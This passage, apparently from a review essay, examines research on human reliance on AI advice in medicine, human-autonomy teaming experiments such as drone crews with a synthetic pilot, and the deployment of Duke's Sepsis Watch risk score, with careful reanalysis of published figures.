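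But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. A doctor who ignored every wrong recommendation might still have scored below one who received correct recommendations on the same cases. Other evidence suggests that bad advice does some harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

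Expertise reduces the influence of wrong AI advice but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they attribute to an AI. The result resembles the earlier finding that people who have never seen an aid fail are more likely to accept its diagnoses unchecked.

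In another experiment, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of assessments. That percentage is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was initially wrong, so it doesn't measure how likely an expert is to give in when the AI contradicts a correct judgement.

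Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images in their experiment. Wrong advice did not overturn correct judgements more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger because the experts gave the AI's number more weight. The complacency experiments had led researchers to expect that busy people would check less. When the advice is a numerical estimate, busy people may check it less thoroughly and move further towards it, which a count of overturned judgements would not show.

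The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In trials without real patients, doctors know that no one will suffer from a mistake. In a trial with real patients, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which consultations the chatbot had assisted, and did hardly better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. It is good evidence against routine copying, but a few serious errors could still have got through without changing how the notes looked on average.

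### How a doctor with an AI can do worse than the AI

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used mistakes that a model actually made rather than planted errors. Their system, CORA, searched guidelines and a textbook, then used a language model, Llama-4 Scout, to answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease and cite its sources. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions and could change each answer after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

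From the published counts, one can work out what happened in all 736 decisions.

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **736** | **608** |

CORA was right in 644 decisions (87.5%), while the doctors who used it were right in 608 (82.6%). If they had accepted all of its answers, they would have been right in 36 more decisions.

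The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions in which they were right and CORA was wrong. But they rejected 61 correct answers from CORA when their own were wrong, and in another 6 decisions they abandoned a right answer even though CORA agreed with it. They therefore lost 67 of CORA's right answers and corrected 31 of its wrong ones, which accounts for the difference of 36. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's, they would have reached 692 right answers, or 94%.

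The same reasoning applies to any reviewer. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *s* the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. The accuracy of the two together is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

which is higher than *a* only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With an AI that is right 87.5% of the time, the reviewer's rate of correcting wrong answers has to be more than 7 times the rate of spoiling right ones. The doctors corrected 33.7% and spoiled 10.4%, a ratio of about 3.2. With an AI that is right 95% of the time the ratio would have to exceed 19, and at 99% it would have to exceed 99. At that level, even a reviewer who caught every error would lower the overall accuracy by spoiling slightly more than 1% of the right answers.

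This adds to Endsley's automation conundrum, because supervisors of a more reliable machine also need to be more selective about when they step in, even if they stay as alert as before.

This result doesn't mean that the hospital should remove the doctor. The calculation treats all errors as equal, but the 31 rescued answers could matter more than the 67 lost ones if they were the most important to patients. The questions also favoured the machine, because the researchers included only those for which CORA had rated its retrieved evidence as sufficient, less than half of the original set. And a doctor on a ward can examine the patient, which a multiple-choice test doesn't allow.

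The study also explains why the 7% in the pathology experiment looked so low. Wrong advice from CORA overturned a right answer in 17 decisions. That is 2.3% of all decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which the initial answer was right and CORA's was wrong. A hospital that relies on doctors to resist bad advice needs the second percentage.

### Explanations and sources

Having the AI explain itself, so that people can see when its reasoning is bad, has produced results as mixed as those for transparency in classical automation. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI did together, but Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate,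 and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

How much effort checking takes may explain some of the disagreement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This fits Bainbridge's concern about the effort of checking. A doctor can check an explanation in seconds if it points to one laboratory result that settles the question. If the explanation is a plausible argument about the whole record, she would have to read the record to judge it, and she may well accept the argument instead.

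The form of the explanation can matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared formats for a model's explanations in radiology. In that experiment, explanations of the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped doctors notice and correct the model's errors.

Links to sources should make checking easier. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors in their study to judge whether each cited text supported CORA's answer. The effects were mixed.

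| Doctor's judgement of the sources | Accepted a correct answer after a wrong one of their own | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The doctors had good reason to use the sources as a guide. On questions that three doctors had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But a text about the right disease or drug can look supportive without containing the fact that decides the question, and in those cases the citations made a wrong answer more convincing. The right-hand column covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so some other feature of those questions could explain part of the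 difference. Even so, a ward whose agent links every claim to a note should not assume that the links will help doctors catch its errors.

### Stated confidence

A system can also address trust calibration by showing how sure it is, so that people know when to check more carefully. This requires the stated confidence to be accurate. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

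A newer trial found a benefit when the rating came from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those who did not.

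The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more effective than it would be in practice. Other models have a fair chance of spotting a mistake that researchers insert into otherwise sound advice. But if ChatGPT-5.1 makes a mistake of its own because the case is hard or the medical literature is misleading, other models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light would then be green. Repeating the trial with natural errors, such as those in the CORA study, would show how much of the benefit remains.

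### Making people commit first

Designers can change the order of the work instead of adding information. They can use cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt quick acceptance, for instance by making people give their own answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that such features reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did. But people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. The features most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition.

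Later tests of forcing functions have had less consistent results. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three forcing functions reduced the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found forcing functions can even make automation bias worse. If forcing functions mainly help people who would have thought hard anyway, they are less useful to the staff who need them most.

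In the CORA study, every doctor committed to an answer before seeing the model's, but doctors still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that wrong advice contradicted. They also refused to change 61 wrong answers, and committing first may have made some of them more reluctant to do so. The study had no group that saw the advice straight away, so it cannot show whether committing first helped or hurt.

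Committing first takes time. A doctor who works out her own plan for each patient before opening the agent's proposal has already done the work the agent was supposed to save her. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors spent an average of 519 seconds on a case with GPT-4 and 565 seconds without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding even one minute to each case would more than cancel a saving of 46 seconds.

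In a lighter version, people question the AI's plan without doing the whole task themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested this with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI showed a step-by-step plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have been worse.

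Participants nevertheless thought the question about changing a step was more helpful. Like Buçinca's result, this means that an organisation can't choose a safeguard by asking staff which one they prefer. The experiment is also one of the few relevant to agents that carry out long tasks. Before leaving an agent to monitor a patient overnight, a doctor could ask what its plan assumes, such as that the latest blood-pressure readings come from a working sensor. However, the experiment used writing tasks, which are very different from monitoring patients, and nobody knows whether such questions would still work after months of nightly use.

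### Learning and keeping the skill to check

Each of these remedies depends on a reviewer who knows enough to recognise a mistake. The trials with doctors were too short to test Bainbridge's prediction that such knowledge fades without practice. The CORA session took about half an hour, and the trials with GPT-4 and GPT-4o took little more than an hour each. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise say that the results of their 420 papers do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skill.

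The best-known randomised evidence on learning comes from a 2025 experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot later did worse without it than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints rather than answers largely avoided this harm. Ghosh and colleagues cite related work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues on beginner programmers. Those who had to explain their reasoning step by step before they received the AI's code stayed engaged and did not just copy it. Attempting a problem before seeing the AI's answer may therefore matter more for learning than for catching errors, because people get practice from the attempt even if the answer later sways them.

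These results concern people who are acquiring a skill. A consultant with twenty years' experience could lose an existing skill at a quite different rate. In medicine, *Large language models in emergency medicine education* finds experimental evidence that structured help from a model can improve immediate diagnostic performance, while the model's convenience may reduce the number of possible diagnoses that trainees come up with themselves. Much of the worry about lasting damage comes from opinion papers and surveys. Researchers observing working clinics have looked for skill loss more directly.

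An organisation could easily miss such a loss in its own figures. Suppose the doctors in the CORA study worked with the system for some years and then caught only half as many of its errors, while everything else stayed the same. They would correct about 15 wrong answers instead of 31, and their overall accuracy would fall only from 82.6% to about 80.5%. A slightly more accurate version of the model would hide even that drop. To detect the change, someone would have to test the doctors without the AI, or count separately how often they were right when the AI was wrong.

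### Which older findings reappear

The table compares findings on classical automation with results for learned systems. "Untested" means the experiments in this section were not designed to answer the question.

| Older finding | Result with learned systems | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aids improve routine performance | People did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations in the 2024 meta-analysis and 0.53 in the 2026 one | Transferred |
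| People follow wrong advice, including trained people | Doctors, radiologists and pathologists all did so, and experience reduced the effect without removing it | Transferred |
| Busy people check less | Under time pressure, the experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study made larger errors after wrong advice, but not more of them | Changed |
| Showing how the machine works has mixed effects | Explanations helped when they made checking easier, and sources that looked relevant made wrong answers more convincing | Transferred |
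| Each task should go to whichever of person and machine does it better | Dividing the work went with better results, but the AI is now often better at the whole decision | Changed |
| People become more careful after they see an aid fail | The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study never learned whether the model's advice had been right | Untested |
| More automation does more harm when it fails | The trials compared AI with no AI, or good advice with bad, and did not vary how much of the task the AI did | Untested |
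| Skill fades without practice | Students learned less mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, but the trials with doctors were too short to show a loss | Untested for experienced professionals |

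## Experiments on teams that include an autonomous agent

The doctor who reads the agent's proposals is only one of the people looking after the patient. Suppose she signs orders for blood cultures and an antibiotic. The nurse should draw the blood first, because the drug can spoil the test. If the agent gives that instruction only to the doctor, or the nurse reads it ten minutes late, the nurse may give the antibiotic first and spoil the test, even though both orders were correct. A trial with one doctor and one adviser can't produce this failure. Researchers who study teams therefore give each member a separate role and record who tells what to whom, and when.

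### A drone crew of three

Since the late 1990s, Cooke's laboratory in Arizona has studied teams that operate a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies the drone, and the photographer operates the camera. For each target, the navigator should tell the pilot where to go and what limits apply to speed and height. The pilot and photographer should then agree on a speed and height for the picture, and the photographer should report whether it came out well. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has 11 or 12 targets.

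Cooke argues that a team's thinking consists of these exchanges more than of what each member knows. A team whose members have all the necessary knowledge can still fail if the right person hears something too late. Her group measures the timing at each target with a coordination score:

κ = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

*I* is the time when the navigator gives the information, *N* is when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and *F* is when the photographer gives feedback. If these happen at 10:00, 10:02 and 10:03, the score is 3/1, or 3. If the navigator waits until 10:01, the score falls to 2.

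Whether a team talks or types affects how soon its members receive messages. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes an experiment in which 10 crews talked over headsets and 10 typed. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message, and the typing crews had lower coordination scores. Their performance was not significantly worse, but shorter delays were associated with better performance. An agent on a ward also communicates in writing, and a nurse with her hands full may take much longer than 10 seconds to open a message.

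### The synthetic pilot

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a synthetic pilot to take one of the three seats. It used ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and thinking, and had about 2,400 if-then rules and a 58,000-word dictionary. The pilot had a good deal of autonomy, but its behaviour came mainly from what its developers wrote, not from machine learning.

In 120 test runs with simple software in the other two seats, the synthetic pilot scored 889, while human pilots averaged 767. With human crewmates, it scored lower than novice human pilots. A hospital that tests an agent on stored records, without staff, could similarly overestimate how well it will perform.

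The main experiment compared three kinds of crew, with 10 crews of each kind. One kind flew with the synthetic pilot, another with a novice human pilot, and the third with an experienced member of the research team, who followed a script for asking questions and passing on information at the right moment. The comparison was published in a journal as *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018). The results below come from the earlier report, in which crews started each mission with 1,000 points and lost points for alarms, missed targets and slow photography.

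| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Experienced human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average crew score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Efficiency at each target | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Observers' ratings of teamwork | Similar to novice crews | Similar to synthetic crews | Highest |
| Team situation awareness | Similar to novice crews | Similar to synthetic crews | Highest |

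The synthetic crews scored 44 points higher than the novice crews, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .178). Cooke and colleagues summarise this result by putting an equals sign between the two, though it doesn't show that they were equal. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 22 points worse to 111 points better for the synthetic crews.

The averages also leave out some failures. The synthetic pilot stopped responding to its crewmates in 4 of its 50 missions, even when they sent well-structured messages on time. The researchers treated the scores from these missions as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This makes sense if the aim is to study coordination with a working agent, but a hospital would want to count the breakdowns. If each of the four missions had scored zero, the synthetic crews' average would have been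 about 270.

Crews with the synthetic pilot also got worse between the first mission and the last, while those with the experienced pilot improved over the first four missions. The novice crews showed no significant change.

### Information before anyone asks

Team researchers distinguish pushing information (offering it unasked) from pulling it (asking for it). Lyons and colleagues cite research in which teams whose members volunteered information generally outperformed teams whose members did not. In an earlier experiment with only human pilots, crews volunteered more updates on their own status as they gained experience. Their questions about one another's status fell from 12.5 to 8.3 per mission, though that fall could be due to chance (p = .10).

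Crews with the synthetic pilot asked for information more often than they volunteered it. The pilot could not understand all the ways people type, so the researchers gave its human crewmates templates for their messages. These may have made it harder to volunteer something unexpected. On the ward, an agent that answers questions well but offers nothing unasked would leave the nurse to work out for herself that she should draw the blood first.

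Crews with the experienced pilot scored 104 points more than crews with the synthetic pilot. Part of the advantage may have come from flying skill, but the experienced pilot also followed a script for asking teammates for information at the right time. Designers could have an agent prompt its teammates in the same way, which might help the team more than making the agent better at its own task.

### When the agent is a person

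Many experiments on human-autonomy teams contain no autonomous agent. Researchers either tell participants that a human crewmate is a machine or have a colleague secretly play the machine, a method known as Wizard of Oz. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied trust and volunteered information in a drone crew whose "AI" was a member of the research team. Cooke defended the method in a keynote, arguing that it lets the team's needs guide the development of the technology. Researchers can find out which messages a crew needs before anyone spends years building an agent to send them.

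The method can show how believing that a crewmate is a machine affects what people do. Cooke and colleagues compared 10 crews who thought the pilot was synthetic with 10 who thought the pilot was a person at another site, although all the pilots were human. The two groups had almost the same average scores, 256 and 259. But the navigators and photographers who thought the pilot was synthetic were more inclined to call the pilot a good team member and to want the same pilot again.

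Other conclusions from this comparison are less secure. Crews who believed their pilot was synthetic made 696 suggestions to one another, against 511 in the other crews, and the researchers inferred that people felt more need to control a machine. But neither the overall difference (p = .45) nor the difference in how the numbers changed over the missions (p = .108) was statistically significant. An early account, *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013), reported that the supposed machine was ignored and its crewmates were terse. In the final data, the crews who believed in the machine sent slightly more messages than the others, but the difference was not significant. The researchers counted messages regardless of length, so they couldn't tell whether the messages were terse.

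It is also unclear how many participants believed the story. Afterwards, 90% of those who had supposedly worked with a synthetic pilot said they had at some point suspected it was human. The researchers think the wording of the question prompted some of those answers and that the true share is unknown.

*What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* reports a larger experiment of this kind, with 46 all-human teams, some of which believed that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. In interviews afterwards, the teams differed in how they described their teamwork. Experiments on belief can help a hospital decide how to introduce an agent to its staff, but they can't show what happens when the agent misreads a note. A person playing the agent can guess what a misspelt message means and rarely stops responding for an entire mission.

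### The review of 76 studies

O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature*, reviewed 76 empirical papers. Each study had to include at least one autonomous agent with its own role in the team. They counted a machine as partly autonomous from the fifth of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, where it proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves. The ward's agent would barely qualify, and only if the staff saw it as having its own role, while the risk score would not qualify.

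The reviewers sorted the factors that researchers had varied into six groups:

- the characteristics of the agent
- the make-up of the team
- the task
- differences between the people
- training
- communication

Some findings were consistent, but the reviewers still called for research into how these factors lead to a team's results. The drone experiments show the need for such research, because the synthetic and novice crews had similar overall scores but differed in how efficiently they handled individual targets. A researcher who recorded only the final score would have missed that difference.

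Results on how much autonomy an agent should have are mixed. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in several studies found highly autonomous agents easier to work with, while people in another considered moderate autonomy more effective. In some experiments, people with low spatial ability gained the most from greater autonomy, so a single setting for a whole hospital may suit some staff badly. Much of this evidence is people's opinion of how well the collaboration went, which is weaker evidence than a measure of their performance.

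Teams that include AI tend to do worse than all-human teams in comparisons. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate review that identified lower trust, weaker shared understanding and coordination problems in teams that include AI. The lower trust may be justified. The coordination problems are more worrying, and they are consistent with the drone crews' lower efficiency with the synthetic pilot. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on ships and crews directed from a distance, likewise attributes some failures to synthetic agents that could not adapt to new or ambiguous situations.

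### What language models change

The message templates in the drone experiment would be unnecessary with a modern language model, which can interpret misspellings and unusual phrasing. But an agent that understands messages may still not know who needs to hear something and when. If it sent every possibly useful fact to the doctor, the nurse and the pharmacist, they could easily miss the instruction about the blood cultures. In the comparison of crews who held different beliefs about the pilot, those who sent more messages tended to score lower. With only 20 crews, the correlation of −.34 could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that more communication is always better.

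People may also bring old expectations to a new agent. *Teamwork in human-machine teaming*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, describes work by Bibyk and colleagues on how beliefs about an agent's abilities can restrict what a team says. Nurses used to software that accepts only short commands might leave out background that would help a language model. People might also expect too much of an agent. *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as...*, a study of conversational AI, raises the possibility that talking in ordinary language makes people see an AI system as more human. They could then assume that it keeps track of the rest of the team as a colleague would.

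An agent that talks can also change how people treat one another. The editorial reports an experiment by Sebo and colleagues in which an agent spoke up for group members whom the others had left out. These members took part more and felt more included, but there was less backchannelling, the murmurs of "yes" and "mm-hm" that show someone is listening.

The research on teams is only partly up to date with the technology. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) credits language models with speeding up the development of autonomous agents, but the 133 papers it reviews date from 2007 to 2024. Most offer little evidence about agents that work through long tasks by themselves. The papers concentrate on assigning roles, delegating work and building a shared understanding, and few examine how a team forms or how it improves over a long period. The review counts one person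 with one agent as a team, so some of its evidence covers only a person working alone with an agent, as in a trial with a single doctor.

Kargarnovin and colleagues reviewed 104 studies from 2015 to 2025 and found that research has shifted since 2020 from demonstrations in controlled settings towards applied work with higher stakes. Healthcare, aviation, defence and emergency response were all well represented, but so were games. The reviewers did not formally assess the quality of each study, because the methods varied too much for a single scale. The review therefore shows which settings researchers study, but not how reliable their findings are.

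### Students, strangers and short missions

The 70 participants in the experiment with the synthetic pilot were students who each came for one seven-hour session. In the comparison of beliefs about the pilot, crew members had not met before. Members of a ward team may work together for years and learn whose warnings to take seriously and who needs reminding. Strangers on their first day have no such habits for an agent to disturb or support. But teams in a hospital that relies on temporary staff may be more like those in the laboratory.

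Team experiments also need many participants to produce a small sample, because each crew has only one score. Those 70 participants formed only 30 crews. With 10 crews in each group, a difference had to be at least about 95 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a large difference when average scores range from 249 to 398, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects of the agent.

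In the comparison of beliefs about the pilot, Cooke and colleagues tried to measure situation awareness by interrupting the typed messages between crew members. The crews were used to waiting for replies and mostly didn't notice the interruptions, so the researchers dropped the measure. On a ward that communicates by text, a nurse could similarly assume that a message from the agent was delayed when it had been lost.

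None of these experiments included management. The researchers chose the roles, the scoring and the agent, and no crew could ask for a different pilot or more time. In a hospital, a manager might remove a nurse from the shift because the agent seemed successful, and the team that the hospital had evaluated would then no longer exist. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, make the related criticism that most of the 76 studies took place in laboratories and had limited applicability to real work.

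### Teammate or tool

Computer scientists have long disagreed about whether designers should think of an agent as a teammate. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman publicly debated Pattie Maes of MIT, who wanted software agents that would use information about a user's interests to act without being asked. Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control.

Those who favour the teammate model emphasise interdependence, which designers may overlook if they see the agent only as the doctor's tool. They also value backup, or helping a colleague who has too much to do. Gupta and colleagues describe a study in which automatic monitoring of workload and training prompted team members to shift tasks among themselves. But they note that developers have mostly designed agents to perform a task independently, so there is less evidence about agents that provide backup themselves.

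Lyons and colleagues also suggest that people may find it easier to make guesses or report uncomfortable facts to a machine, because it doesn't judge them. This advantage could have a drawback for the team. A junior doctor who asks the agent about an unfamiliar dose may get a good answer, but her consultant won't find out that she needed to ask.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) replied to *Coactive Design* that "computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners." He thinks designers can combine a high degree of automation with a high degree of human control, as in a digital camera that sets the focus but leaves the choice of picture to the photographer. In a later essay, *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he proposed "supertools" instead of teammates. He argued that people are responsible for the outcome, so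 they must be able to anticipate what the automation will do. He also wanted activity logs that investigators could examine after a failure.

Shneiderman worries that designs and names can encourage misplaced trust. His example is Tesla's "Autopilot", a name that suggests the car can do more than it can, and that can make drivers less vigilant. But an autopilot is a tool, so the example shows the danger of overstating what a machine can do, whatever the machine is called.

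In an experiment that Nass and colleagues published in 1996, people who were made interdependent with a computer considered its information better and conformed to it more than people who were not. Supporters of the teammate model can cite work by Walliser and colleagues in which teams did better when people regarded the machine as a teammate rather than a tool. The two results are compatible, since relying more on a machine helps when it is right. But a feeling of partnership may raise people's trust in a machine without matching that trust to the machine's reliability.

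The argument about responsibility rests on reasoning more than on experiments. If staff think of the agent as a colleague, they may feel that a missed allergy was partly its fault, although an agent can't answer to a patient or a court. Calling it a tool makes a doctor seem responsible for whatever it does, even when the supplier changed it overnight without telling her. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, similarly criticise the phrase "human in the loop", which can help an organisation avoid accountability because it doesn't specify what the person does. They also criticise Shneiderman's reversal of the phrase, "computers in the loop". Whichever word a hospital prefers for the agent, it has to state who checks the agent's orders, who approves its updates and who answers for each.

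Designers can resolve part of the disagreement by separating two ideas that the word "teammate" combines. Berretta and colleagues describe teaming as the closest form of interdependent collaboration together with social bonding. The ward needs the interdependence, because the nurse, the doctor and the agent each have information that the others lack. Nothing in the drone experiments suggests that it also needs the bonding. An agent could send the nurse a timely message about the blood cultures without having a human name, acting friendly or claiming to be her colleague.

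Gupta and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They accept that people may interact with AI agents as distinct members of a team, but they don't regard the agents as people's peers, because an agent's goals come from its designers and may include profit. A supplier that charges the hospital for each analysis has a reason to make the agent propose more of them. A nurse who thought a human colleague was ordering too many tests could try to persuade him to stop, but with the agent she would need a manager who could change its settings or the contract.

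## Observation of AI systems in use inside organisations

Unlike the crews in the drone experiments, people in organisations can change the system, the staffing and the rules. They often do so within weeks of getting a new system, and some researchers study what happens next. Ethnographers watch staff at work and interview them. In field trials, researchers give a system to some staff and not to others during ordinary work. Others send out surveys or analyse the records people leave as they use a system.

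Ethnography can reveal tasks that nobody planned, but it usually covers a single site. Records cover thousands of cases but seldom show why people acted as they did. Outside field trials, researchers don't control who gets the system, so many results have more than one possible explanation.

### The nurses who made a sepsis model usable

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, a risk score based on machine learning, in its emergency department. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how the hospital built and introduced it. Most of them had worked on the tool, but an independently funded anthropologist conducted the 27 interviews and spent more than 30 hours watching staff at work.

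An earlier warning system at the hospital had shown pop-ups in patients' records, more than 100 a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of them. The new design therefore showed the scores to a rapid-response nurse on a tablet instead of sending alerts directly to busy emergency doctors. The nurse's normal job is to help patients anywhere in the hospital who suddenly get worse. She phoned the emergency doctor about each high-risk patient, and the doctor decided whether to treat for sepsis.

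*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) reports that clinicians thought most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up, not missed diagnoses. Figures from before the software's launch support them. Within three hours, 90% of emergency patients with sepsis had a blood culture, but only 51% had the culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. The team therefore built much of the software to track treatment after diagnosis. A laboratory test of how well nurses and the model detected sepsis would not have measured this follow-up.

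The design also created unplanned work. At first, the rapid-response nurse called a charge nurse, who managed incoming patients and was supposed to pass the message to the bedside nurse. The team soon had the rapid-response nurse call the bedside nurse directly. The rapid-response nurses also started using a standard paper form alongside the tablet. When the developers updated the software, they added some functions the nurses needed but did not try to replace the form.

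Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this work repair because the new system had disrupted how people normally dealt with one another. Rapid-response nurses had seldom worked with emergency doctors before the launch, but now they had to phone them about patients the doctors were already treating. The nurses worked out how to bring up a risk score without seeming to challenge the doctor's judgement. They also drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules, according to *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk with two of the people involved. Elish and Watkins argue that organisations often overlook and undervalue such work. Most of it would not have shown up in a record of the minutes nurses spent on the tablet.

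The developers had not tried to make the model explain its scores. Sendak and colleagues argue that doctors routinely use laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, and that nobody fully understands why sepsis develops. The developers instead built trust by testing the model on the hospital's own patients, running it silently for three months, and giving staff a one-page sheet that stated its purpose, its accuracy and when not to use it.

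According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, some doctors asked the nurses why the model had picked out a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," said Dina Sarro, one of the nurses. Without a reason for each score, the nurses had to persuade the doctors themselves. Giving reasons might not have improved the doctors' decisions, though, because explanations have had mixed effects in experiments.

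Sendak and colleagues report that staff may have trusted the model too readily at first and adjusted over time. The cut-off for an alert may have helped them adjust, because only 20% of the patients above it were true cases. A nurse who followed up her calls would soon have learned that the model was often wrong. Participants in the complacency experiments had far fewer failures to learn from.

The whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting work by students and trainees. Neither Duke paper reports whether patients did better. Several of the developers are named as inventors of the model, which the university licensed to a company. The studies are therefore much better evidence of what it took to make the system usable than of whether the effort was worthwhile.

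### How many alerts a nurse can answer

Because deterioration is rare, most of a risk score's alerts can be false, and each one still takes a nurse's time. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and that a score flags 80% of them and 10% of the others. It will produce 107 alerts, of which only 8 are true. If each alert takes a nurse five minutes to check, she will spend almost nine hours finding 8 patients, or about 67 minutes for each.

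To match Sepsis Watch, where 20% of high-risk alerts were true, this score could produce only 32 false alerts for its 8 true ones. It would have to flag 3.2% of the patients who are not deteriorating instead of 10%, which would reduce the nurse's work to 3 hours and 20 minutes. The Duke team first agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, and took the number of alerts into account when they set the cut-off. On an average day, the software showed about 7 patients at high risk and 14 who already met the criteria for sepsis.

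Many hospital alarms are much less accurate. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid. It also cites up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care, or about one every four minutes.

The share of alerts that are true doesn't show how much work each alert causes. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California introduced BioButton, a wearable chest sensor that tracks patients' heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague, reporting that vital signs had changed without giving specifics. Even when such an alert is correct, the nurse has to find out what has changed and whether it matters.

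### A field trial in Nairobi clinics

Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether a system improves care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without a language-model assistant across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics that Penda Health runs in Nairobi. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, was a partner in the research, so it had an interest in the result.

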